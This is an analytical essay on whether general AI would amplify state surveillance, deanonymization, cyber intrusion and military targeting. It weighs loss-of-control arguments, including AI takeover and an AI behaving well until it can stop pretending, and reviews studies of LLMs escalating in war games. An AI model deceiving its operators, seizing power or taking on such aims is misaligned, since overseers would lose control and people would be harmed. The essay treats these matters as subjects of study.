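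These are critical commentaries, and none compares the government's pace with that of private companies. They show that agencies are using the tools, but not that the tools work well or that officials could run them without much human help. Most of the tools are also narrow, so the examples support Transformer at least as much as they support the argument about AGI. It is plausible but unproven that states adopt repressive AI faster than firms adopt productive AI.

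#### Mueller's case against the concept of AGI

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *The Myth of AGI* (2024) that AGI is an illusion that distorts policy and distracts from governing real digital systems. He thinks the concept combines several mistaken beliefs: that a machine could have general intelligence, that it would have desires and an urge to survive as living things do, and that being better at calculation would give it power over physical resources and institutions.

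The last of these criticisms is a useful warning about scenarios that skip the steps between a clever machine and world conquest. But much of the argument about misuse does not depend on the term "AGI". The question can be whether software that did the work of analysts, pilots and propagandists without supervision would make repression easier. Such software would not need desires of its own, because the ruler would supply the goals.

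### Loss of control may matter more than misuse

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Amodei worries about the right technology but ranks its dangers badly. He argues in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that Amodei's "country of geniuses" could obviously take over the world by itself, so anyone who controlled it could too. An AI that could break into any computer and understand everything it found could do far more than read people's messages. He therefore suggests that surveillance should be "rather far down on your list of worries".

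This objection depends on AI having a reason to seek power, and Mowshowitz's is that power helps with almost any goal. Amodei accuses pessimists of assuming that an AI would pursue one narrow goal obsessively, like the machine in a well-known thought experiment that turns everything into paperclips. Mowshowitz quotes a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers to warn about such systems. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that wanted a hundred different things would be just as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips, because more resources would help it get all of them.

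Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the full case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them part by part, and so cannot choose the systems' goals. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, would probably end up with goals that nobody intended. It would also have uses for the resources people need to live. If they are right, it hardly matters whether a democracy or a dictator builds such a system, because neither would control it for long.

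Mowshowitz does not expect rival AIs to keep one another in check as people do. A person can be in only one place at a time, has limited capacity and eventually dies, so anyone who wants a lot of power needs help from people who may refuse. Many AIs would be copies of the same model and might coordinate almost perfectly. He also thinks the inhabitants of Amodei's imaginary country would start improving AI and robotics, so a dictator might never command a stable, obedient workforce for long.

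Narayanan and Kapoor reject much of this. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI disastrously defies the intentions of its developer or user, a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. They expect organisations to test a system on minor decisions before trusting it with major ones. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a power station. People who fear loss of control answer that a capable system could behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and say AI can help to detect it. A government that hurried its drones into service might skip the early tests on minor decisions, which would weaken their argument.

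#### Why misuse could still come first

Mowshowitz infers what an owner could do with an AI from what the AI could do alone. The reverse inference does not always hold. A president can contribute an army, a budget and legal authority, while an AI that could run a drone corps might have no way to create one. Some systems could therefore be capable enough to protect a ruler but not to overthrow one. The difference would shrink as the ruler handed over more control, since an AI that already ran the drones would no longer need anyone to buy them.

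People can also misuse an AI that has no misaligned goals. In *Two different meanings of "misuse"*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris separates weak actors who gain dangerous abilities from powerful actors who use AI to tighten their control. Developers can train a model to refuse a terrorist's request for a bioweapon. Such training works less well against powerful actors, because they often legitimately own the system and have authorised what it does. An AI that did exactly what the head of a secret police force wanted would be dangerous because it was fully under control.

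Better control of AI could make this danger worse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting work on superintelligence and gives the difficulty of alignment as one reason. But it also warns that a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might heavily concentrate power in their hands.

Whether loss of control should rank higher depends partly on timing. Early in 2026, Mowshowitz gave less than a 10% chance that AI as capable as Amodei describes would exist by the end of 2027. If AI that can staff a secret police force arrives five years before AI that can seize a country for itself, several governments could entrench themselves in that time, and people would suffer under them whatever happened later. If the interval is only a few months, Mowshowitz is probably right to put surveillance low on the list. There is no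 good way yet to estimate how long the interval would be.

The two concerns overlap. Mowshowitz calls misuse a real threat and expects the foundations of democracy to stop working once states no longer need many people to carry out their will. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of people who have spoken about AI risk, finds eight speakers who blame human misuse because they see AI as a tool without a will of its own. Seven describe how concentrated AI could bring authoritarian control. It identifies a disagreement over whether misuse replaces the risk from autonomous systems or adds to it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates misuse from misalignment only to make them easier to explain, and considers it highly likely that both will occur.

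### What each view predicts

The table sets these views beside the argument that AGI amplifies existing harms. Most entries are inferred from the arguments, because few of the writers made forecasts in this form. Some evidence will fit several rows, and wide use of face recognition fits all of them. It would be more informative to see a more general system take over work that narrow tools leave to people, or to test persuasion on people who stood to lose something that mattered to them by changing their minds. The absence of an AI takeover so far is weak evidence against the fear of losing control, because people with that fear expect a takeover only from much more capable systems.

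| View | Surveillance | Weapons | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI amplifies existing harms | States watch many more people once AI can read files and plan arrests as well as recognise faces | Commanders need far fewer people to plan and carry out attacks | AI that runs whole campaigns changes more minds than people using narrow tools |
| Narrow AI is enough | Face recognition and number-plate readers cause serious harm before AGI exists | Drones with simple target recognition kill on a large scale before AGI exists | Cheap fakes and flattering chatbots cause serious harm before AGI exists |
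| Institutions set the pace | AI strengthens surveillance, but errors, blind spots and disobedient officials limit it | No prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI | AI does no better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests |
| Loss of control outranks misuse | AI that can monitor everyone does not stay under its owner's control for long | Sufficiently capable AI turns weapons to its own ends | AI deceives its operators as well as the public |

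## Does general AI make mass surveillance workable?

Governments already collect more information about people than anyone can read. McKenzie says in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* that American banks send roughly 4 million suspicious transaction reports a year to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, which reads almost none of them. AI would make surveillance of a whole population workable if it could read such records and follow up on what it found, at a price a state could afford and with few enough mistakes.

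Mass surveillance involves collecting data, interpreting it, linking it to a person and acting on it. Narrow AI has changed all four steps, but people still do most of the thinking.

### From camera to arrest

Of the steps in mass surveillance, collecting data needs the least help from general AI. China has more than 600 million surveillance cameras, according to *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026). Shahid (2026) reports in *Surveillance Technologies* that Flock's cameras scan 20 billion vehicles a month in the United States. Government agencies also buy records of phone locations and purchases that companies gather in the course of business. *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026) describes contractors such as Palantir and Babel Street pooling Americans' personal data in huge government databases.

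At the interpreting step, a number-plate reader only turns pictures of plates into letters and digits, and it sometimes misreads them. In April 2024, a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, misread Brandon Upchurch's plate and flagged his truck as stolen. Police reached him within minutes, set a dog on him and arrested him. A general-purpose model, by contrast, can read almost anything, including slang, a rambling complaint or a joke about a minister. An essay in The Argument uses Hitzig's distinction between surveillance, which tracks what people do, and spying, which works out what they intend. Data collection long outpaced anyone's ability to interpret it, and the essay argues that AI can now do the spying too.

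Face recognition software identifies a person by comparing a face in the street with a gallery of photographs, and a number plate identifies a car's owner through its registration. Both methods need a record of the right kind to match against. A general-purpose model can join records that have no common format, such as an anonymous post about night shifts at a hospital, a staff rota and an advertisement for a lost dog. Some links take less work. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, notes that using an X account once to log in to a delivery service can tie the account to a real name and perhaps a home address.

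Speed cameras already automate most of the last step by detecting the offence and identifying the car so that a fine can be sent. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* predicts that similar systems will enforce any rule, with immediate fines. That could work for rules a sensor can check, such as a curfew. Detective work is less straightforward, because someone has to notice, for example, that two suspects once shared an address, ask for the phone records, and drop the lead if it goes nowhere. A general AI would add the ability to pursue such leads unaided.

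### The price of watching every camera

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (March 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues that some forms of mass surveillance are already legal in the United States. He says they have been impractical because no agency has the staff to watch every feed or read every message.

Patel's estimate assumes 100 million cameras, with a model processing one frame from each camera every ten seconds. Each frame uses 1,000 tokens, the units in which models take in text and images. At that rate, one camera produces about 3.15 million frames a year, or 3.15 billion tokens. An openly available model that can interpret images costs about $0.10 per million tokens, so each camera costs about $315 a year to monitor. All 100 million cost about $31.5 billion a year, which Patel rounds to $30 billion.

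Human guards would cost far more than software. If one guard could follow 50 feeds at once, watching every camera day and night would take about 8.4 million guards working 40-hour weeks. At $40,000 each, their wages would total $336 billion a year. By this rough comparison, the software already costs less than a tenth as much. It also avoids the need to employ so many people who might object to the work or talk about it.

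Patel gives no source for the number of cameras, but it is plausible. *I want the deal that the US government got*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a court brief that put the number at about 70 million in 2018. With 70 million cameras, the bill would be $22 billion.

The interval between frames matters more. A car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 140 metres in ten seconds, so it could pass many cameras unseen if the system analysed only one frame every ten seconds. Analysing one frame a second would catch most cars but raise the cost to $315 billion. But much footage shows an empty corridor or a parked van, and simple software can discard frames in which nothing has moved. If it discarded nine frames in ten, the cost of analysing footage once a second would fall back to $31.5 billion.

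A budget of 1,000 tokens per frame may be enough to describe a scene, but reading a badge across a street would probably take a sharper picture and more tokens. Patel also counts only input tokens. The model produces output too, and suppliers usually charge more for it. At 100 output tokens per frame and $0.40 per million tokens, this would add $12.6 billion to the cost.

The $0.10 price is what a customer might pay for an ordinary amount of use. Watching every camera would mean processing 10 billion tokens every second, and an agency might have to build its own data centres to do that. It would also need access to the footage. Many cameras belong to shops and households and store their recordings on site, and the estimate leaves out the cost of connecting them and making their owners agree.

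Patel then assumes that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper every year. He cites no evidence for that rate, so the table also shows slower price declines from the 2026 figure of $31.5 billion.

| Yearly fall in price | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a tenth | $3.15 billion | $315 million | $3.15 million |
| To a third | $10.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $390 million |
| To a half | $15.8 billion | $7.9 billion | $2 billion |

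Patel suggests that by 2030 the whole job might cost less than remodelling the White House. Prices would have to fall at close to the fastest rate for that to happen. Even then, the model's fee would soon be a small part of the total, because cables, storage and electricity do not become ten times cheaper each year. But a rich state could afford $2 billion. If prices only halved each year, mass viewing would still become affordable, but later than he suggests.

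The money pays for a description of each frame, such as "a man in a blue coat crosses the car park". To find out who he is and where he went next, the system would need face recognition or some other link between cameras. Patel's estimate therefore covers only the cost of interpreting video, not the full cost of a surveillance state. Text should be cheaper to interpret because it takes far fewer tokens.

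### Finding out who wrote something

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues tested how much language models could infer about people from what they wrote online. They took 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments and labelled up to eight facts about each writer, including age, income, location and relationship status. They then gave the comments to nine models. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and the model recognises this as a traffic manoeuvre particular to Melbourne.

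The models cost about a hundredth as much as people and took 1/240 of the time. After a commercial tool removed place names and other obvious clues, GPT-4 could still infer about 55% of locations, down from 86%.

These results are now old, and the test was fairly easy for the models. The researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal such facts, and scored only the labels they felt reasonably sure of. The accuracy figure is therefore a poor measure of how often a model would invent an income for someone who had given no clue to it. The labels were also the researchers' own judgements, which nobody checked with the people who wrote the posts.

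Knowing that someone is a 47-year-old woman in Melbourne is not enough to identify her. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested the further step of identifying people. They report recall, the share of findable people whom the system identifies correctly, and precision, the share of its answers that are right. A system can usually raise its precision by answering only when it is very confident, but it then finds fewer people.

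One experiment gives a small example of a system pursuing a lead unaided. The researchers used 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each person's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to a model that could search the web. The model named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, so it identified 67% of the group and was right in 90% of the cases where it gave a name. Each search cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might need hours.

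In another experiment, researchers started with known people and looked for their hidden accounts, trying to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, their system found 45.1% of the right accounts, while an older statistical method found 0.1%. Recall, the share of right accounts found, fell slowly as the pool grew. The researchers estimate that at 90% precision it would still be about 27% with 100 million candidates, although that is a very long extrapolation from 89,000.

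People who reveal less are much harder to find. When 9,781 Reddit users could be matched only by what they had written about films in different forums, recall at 90% precision was 8.5%. Recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

People who publish a link to their LinkedIn page are not hiding, which is an obvious weakness of the test. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high for real targets, though they argue that the rate of wrong answers should carry over. They also tried the system on 33 scientists whose names had been withheld, using interviews that Anthropic had published with some details removed. It identified 9 correctly, as far as the researchers could tell, and 2 wrongly. A dissident would presumably write less than a scientist describing a project, and might plant false clues.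 But a secret police force would have phone and travel records that the researchers lacked.

The models used clues that a good investigator would also notice, but did the work at a lower cost. This fits Brundage and colleagues' account of AI expanding existing threats.

### Could AI get at data the state doesn't have?

A government can often get records at home by ordering a company to hand them over, or by buying them. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant for long-term location records from phone companies, so Patel's claim that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with a bank or phone company is a little too strong. But agencies have continued to buy location data from brokers. An exile's laptop or a foreign company's customer files are harder to get, and a state usually has to break in to read them.

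Amodei expects sufficiently powerful AI to manage this with almost any computer system. The best recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI reported that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models took control of it without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz,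 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and that the models did original security research during the test.

The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could get them to do. The network had automatic protection but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intrusion and respond. One important Windows protection was off, some updates were missing, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks.

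A messaging company with security engineers on duty overnight would be harder to attack than the target in this test, and Amodei's prediction goes far beyond what the test showed. But even if a defended network took a hundred times as much computing, the attack would cost $16,800, less than a skilled hacker earns in a few months.

The largest intelligence services already employ many hackers, so for them AI would mostly mean more break-ins. A small autocracy that has never had a good hacking unit could gain more. If it could not get a commercial model without safeguards, it might use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. In 2025, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months in AISI's cyber tests. The gap later narrowed, although AISI warns that open-weight models may not match the latest jumps in ability as quickly.

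### The problem of false alarms

More data also means more chances to accuse the wrong person. Suppose a government is looking for 3,300 people in a country of 330 million, and its system detects 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag about 3,270 of the people sought and wrongly flag about 330,000 others, so roughly one flag in a hundred will be right.

The figures are hypothetical and describe a very accurate system. Innocent people outnumber the people sought by so much that even a tiny error rate among them produces most of the flags. Critics have long used this arithmetic to argue that searching a whole population for a few terrorists wastes police time.

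Cheap AI review of the flagged people weakens that argument. If a detective needed two working days to check each person, getting through the list would take about 2,700 detectives a year. AI could review everyone on the list for about $1.3 million at $4 a person, the top of the range in the Hacker News experiment. If the review kept 95% of the people sought and 1% of the others, it would leave about 3,100 correct names and 3,300 wrong ones, which about 50 detectives could check in a year.

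The second check has to use new evidence, though. If the error began with a wrong birth date in a database, a model that consults the same database will not catch it. In Toledo, a second look at the plate could have cleared Upchurch's truck. If a system flags someone for sounding angry, it is much harder to say what would clear them, because there may be no other fact to check.

Lermen and colleagues report a result that seems more encouraging for anyone trying to find a few people in a crowd. It is impressive if it holds, but their data can hardly establish it. They split Reddit users' histories into two profiles and estimated that, if only one profile in 10,000 had a true match, their system would still find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision. In a million profiles, that means finding 9 of the 100 true matches while making only one mistake among nearly a million profiles without a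 match. The researchers tested about 5,000 such profiles. If the system's real error rate were one in 5,000, it would produce about 200 wrong answers along with the 9 correct ones.

A repressive state may not need to solve the problem of false flags, since its mistakes frighten people too. It might accept 330,000 of them if most led only to a warning phone call or a refused passport, although Anastasopoulos and Lian's point about backlash still applies.

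The arithmetic also changes when the state is looking for something common. If a tenth of the population privately disliked the government, the same system would flag about 32.7 million critics and 297,000 others, so more than 99% of its flags would be right. A 99% detection rate is less plausible for private opinions, because nobody has a reliable list of them to test a system against. Even so, false alarms protect people much less from a government that treats ordinary discontent as a crime than from one looking for a handful of bombers.

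### What governments already do

Some governments have begun to use general-purpose models for surveillance. Sabin (2026), in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, reports that Anthropic described several cases of governments using its model to monitor people. Antipov (2026), in the Russian report *Один человек вместо разведотдела* ("One person instead of an intelligence department"), describes Claude helping authorities turn vast amounts of data into ready-made lists of targets. Producing such lists involves interpreting and linking data, the two steps where narrow systems leave the most work to analysts.

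Evidence about intelligence agencies is thinner because they keep their methods secret. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that they appear to use AI to analyze vast quantities of public and private data, and that the software can likely map relationships and identify targets. Much of this is inference, as the careful wording suggests. In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026), the lawyer Faiza Patel warns that the Pentagon could use its commercial language models to monitor Americans. Her companion article, *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026), argues that using such models on foreign intelligence weakens the rules meant to protect Americans whose messages end up in it. Both are arguments about what the government could do with access to the models.

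Anthropic's cases are the firmest evidence that states want general-purpose models for surveillance, but they are a partial sample, because the company can look for misuse of its own model but not of one that a ministry runs on its own computers. A list of targets that was produced quickly may also be wrong. To judge whether one person has replaced a department, we would need to know how many analysts produced such lists before, how many still check them, and how often the people on them are the ones the government wanted.

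## Does general AI add to the capacity to kill?

An army that uses AI to choose whom to bomb starts with much the same task as a police force choosing whom to arrest, since both have to turn a mass of records and images into a list. Killing on a large scale also requires deciding which targets to strike, guiding each weapon, coordinating the weapons when there are many, producing them in quantity and designing new ones when the enemy adapts. AI can help with all of these tasks, but generality matters much more for some than for others.

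| Part of the work | What narrow AI can do | What generality could add |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Pick out vehicles in images and flag people whose records resemble those of known militants | Read reports, notice contradictions and work out what a building is for |
| Deciding to strike | Apply a fixed rule | Weigh military value against likely civilian deaths |
| Guiding the weapon | Steer a drone to a vehicle despite jamming | Little, except judgement about unusual targets |
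| Coordinating many weapons | Assign weapons to targets and keep drones apart | Run an operation after the plan has failed |
| Producing weapons | Control machines and inspect parts | Manage suppliers and reorganise factories |
| Designing weapons | Improve one component | Run a whole research programme |

### Finding targets

The US military finds many of its targets with the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps to plan strikes. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how narrow AI marks possible targets in satellite images and drone video, and analysts check the labels. This removes the same bottleneck as in surveillance, the time people need to review what is collected. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years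 to review the images the company collects in a day.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting team that many people consider the most efficient in American history. The corps needed about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 on the wartime team. An exercise is easier than a war, but the reduction in staff is still enormous. Little of it can have come from general-purpose models, because Anthropic's Claude has supplied Maven's language abilities, and the partnership that brought Claude to classified networks dates only from November 2024. Much of the reduction may not have come from AI at all, since Maven's founding director recalls that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data.

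The contribution of general-purpose models since then is less clear. Analysts can question them in ordinary language, and the models can suggest courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An anonymous official at the agency that analyses US satellite imagery credits them with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. If that is right, generality already matters a good deal, but this is one official's estimate of speed, not accuracy. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, cites reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow.

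### Lavender and the 20-second check

Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza told +972 Magazine that the army relied almost completely on a system called Lavender in the first weeks, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants (*‘Lavender’*, April 2024). One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male (reproduced in Longreads, 2024).

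At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Human approval at that speed hardly slows the machine down. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The accounts of six sources with direct experience are hard to dismiss, but outsiders cannot check their figures.

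Lavender was narrow AI, and by the officers' account it produced more names than the army was willing to examine. The Conversation describes a companion system that alerted the military when marked men returned home, often to their families. A more general system could check the intelligence behind each name, which the officers skipped. Depending on what commanders wanted, an army could use those checks to spare people marked by mistake or to get through a list ten times as long.

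### General-purpose models in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS thinks is ten times what was possible before the system existed. By the end of the first month, the total had reached 13,000, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that this scale and pace were new, since armies had used AI in targeting for years.

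Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, confirmed in March that they were using a "variety of advanced AI tools". In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. By September, more than 100,000 people were using Maven, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

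Most of the public information about Claude's role comes from unnamed sources. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) repeats the Wall Street Journal's list of uses, which includes intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. But Defense One (2026) points out that Claude is only one part of Maven, so Maven's targets did not necessarily come from a language model. In June, a senior Pentagon official said the strikes had also involved Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) ("US army alleged to have used Grok in attacks on Iran"). The Pentagon and Palantir, Maven's main contractor, declined to tell Al-Monitor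 (2026) how well the system had performed.

#### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and other counts differ slightly. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, though US officials have told several news outlets that American forces carried out the strike.

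Accounts conflict over AI's role in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the humans who had built target lists before the war. In September, a Bloomberg investigation cited officials involved in the inquiry who blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan's (2026) summary of the investigation, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, oversimplifies the finding in its headline. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus told a conference in October that he believed a person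 had made the final decision.

Nearly all of these accounts could be true at once. Someone may have left an old record in a database, the software may have recommended the site because of it, and a hurried officer may have approved the strike.

Armies also struck the wrong targets before they had language models. A US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people in 2015, and another US strike killed ten civilians in 2021, according to Lawfare. A single disaster is therefore weak evidence of whether AI makes errors more frequent. But even if the error rate stays the same, more strikes produce more errors. If 1% of strikes hit the wrong place, 100 strikes a day produce one error and 1,000 produce ten, so AI would have to cut the error rate to a tenth to keep the number of errors level. AI might help reduce the rate. US Central Command has since expanded its use of AI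 to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

### Language models in simulated wars

Leaders also have to decide whether to start or escalate a war, and researchers have used games to test how language models handle that choice. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had one model play the leaders of all eight fictional nations in each game. Over 14 simulated days, each leader chose daily from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. They ran ten games for each of five models in each of three scenarios, or 150 in all.

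All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. The models trained for safety rarely launched nuclear attacks. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did, and such attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in the scenario that began peacefully. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7% of the time. All these models are now obsolete.

Small changes to the instructions can make a large difference. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with a small model. When they added fewer than 50 words asking it to think about de-escalation before acting, the average escalation score fell by 57% and the nuclear attacks stopped. They tested only one model, in the peaceful scenario.

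Newer models were far more aggressive in a different game. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action that could differ from it. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, though in two of these cases the model had chosen a less extreme action and the game randomly escalated it to simulate an accident.

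In Payne's war games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a time limit and in all of the games with one. A military that tested a model only without deadlines could badly underestimate how likely it is to escalate.

A model advising a real government may not behave the same way. The rules gave territory to the side that escalated further, and a large enough lead won the game. Some scenarios warned the leader that the opportunity might not come again, and one of the two leaders had a reputation for bravado. The models may have played to win a game in which nobody could die. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, and no humans played the same game for comparison.

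A larger test had less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues put 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, although threats to do so were much more common.

The gap between 2% and 95% is smaller than it looks, because the first is a share of answers and the second a share of games. An average game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of leading to nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The rules and the presence of an opponent probably explain much of the remaining gap.

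Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. In the crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the prompts, and for 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This inconsistency is a serious fault in an adviser, since a general could get a different answer by asking again. This test had no human comparison either, and human experts might also disagree with one another.

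Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control. Models are more likely to influence a decision earlier, when staff use them to assess a crisis and draw up the options that reach a leader. An AGI might give better advice than today's models, but an exhausted president would also find that advice harder to reject.

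### The last seconds of flight

In Ukraine, narrow AI already guides very large numbers of weapons. Russian jamming often breaks the radio link between a drone and its operator as the drone nears its target. Trench Art, a site that covers the war, reports that AI has largely solved this problem by steering the drone after the link fails. Ukrainian forces widely adopted this guidance for small, short-range drones in 2025 and for longer-range ones in 2026. Drones can also navigate without satellite signals by comparing the roads and rivers below them with stored images, according to a Ukrainian ministry's account reported by Euromaidan Press (2026).

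Guiding a drone in its last seconds of flight is different from choosing its target. If an operator picks out a lorry on a screen and the drone flies the last kilometre by itself, a person has still chosen the target. If the operator sends the drone to search a road and attack any lorry it recognises, the software chooses the target, and the drone is an autonomous weapon of the kind diplomats discussed in Geneva in November 2026. Both drones could carry the same camera and computer. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes stand-alone software that provides target recognition, navigation and the final approach for many kinds of drone, so moving from guidance to selection may take little more than a change of settings.

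The Hornet, an American-designed attack drone, is close to this boundary. Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them in the three months to early September 2026, a defence source told Janes (2026), and most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Janes describes a tracking system that can detect, follow and attack targets autonomously. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, says such drones home in "semi-autonomously". So software is guiding thousands of attacks, but it is unclear how often a person approved the particular vehicle to be attacked.

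There is no reliable public hit rate for AI-guided drones. RSIS reports that analysts assessed 130 strikes by drones of this class on Russian logistics vehicles in May. Dividing that by the roughly 3,300 Hornets used in an average month of the summer would not give a hit rate, because the months differ, analysts see only some of the strikes, and Hornets attack other things too. Radio jamming cannot affect drones that a person steers through a fibre-optic cable, but Army Technology repeats a claim that as many as 80% of them miss. Even a drone with a perfect connection may fail to find a suitable target.

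Generality would probably add little to this part of the work. A general system might recognise that a lorry was carrying refugees, which a vehicle detector would miss. But the most capable models run in data centres, on hardware that a drone costing a few thousand dollars cannot carry. If the drone relied on a remote model instead, jamming would again be a problem.

### Coordinating many weapons

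Narrow software can also coordinate weapons as long as events go to plan. Maven already ranks the aircraft and missiles available for a strike by distance, fuel and time to target. Similar methods can assign a hundred drones to a hundred targets and keep them from colliding.

Plans seldom hold for long, though. A bridge is down, a friendly unit is in the wrong place, or the enemy has moved its headquarters into a hospital. Staff officers now deal with such surprises, but they could not do so for 10,000 drones at once. An AGI could assign a copy of itself to every small group of drones, and if the copies obeyed, none would hesitate to fire as some soldiers do. Generality would probably add most to an attack in this way, by letting a few commanders direct a force that now needs thousands of officers. The copies would also share flaws, so an error that one officer might make could occur across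 the whole force.

### Factories, explosives and jamming

Software costs almost nothing to copy, but every drone needs a battery, motors, explosives and someone or something to assemble it. Critics of the most dramatic forecasts can reasonably argue that these requirements limit killing more than intelligence does. Amodei imagines millions or billions of drones. Ukraine used Hornets at a rate of about 40,000 a year, so a million would last it 25 years. RSIS puts the cost of each drone in the thousands of dollars. At a plausible $5,000 each, a million would cost $5 billion and a billion would cost $5 trillion. A rich state could afford a million if it could get enough batteries and explosives, but no state could easily afford a billion.

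The war with Iran suggests a further limit, since finding targets faster gave the United States more to destroy but did not make Iran give in. In July, Cooper told the Pentagon that the list of targets had been "mostly exhausted", according to O'Connor's sources, yet in late November Iran was still attacking US forces and shipping. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

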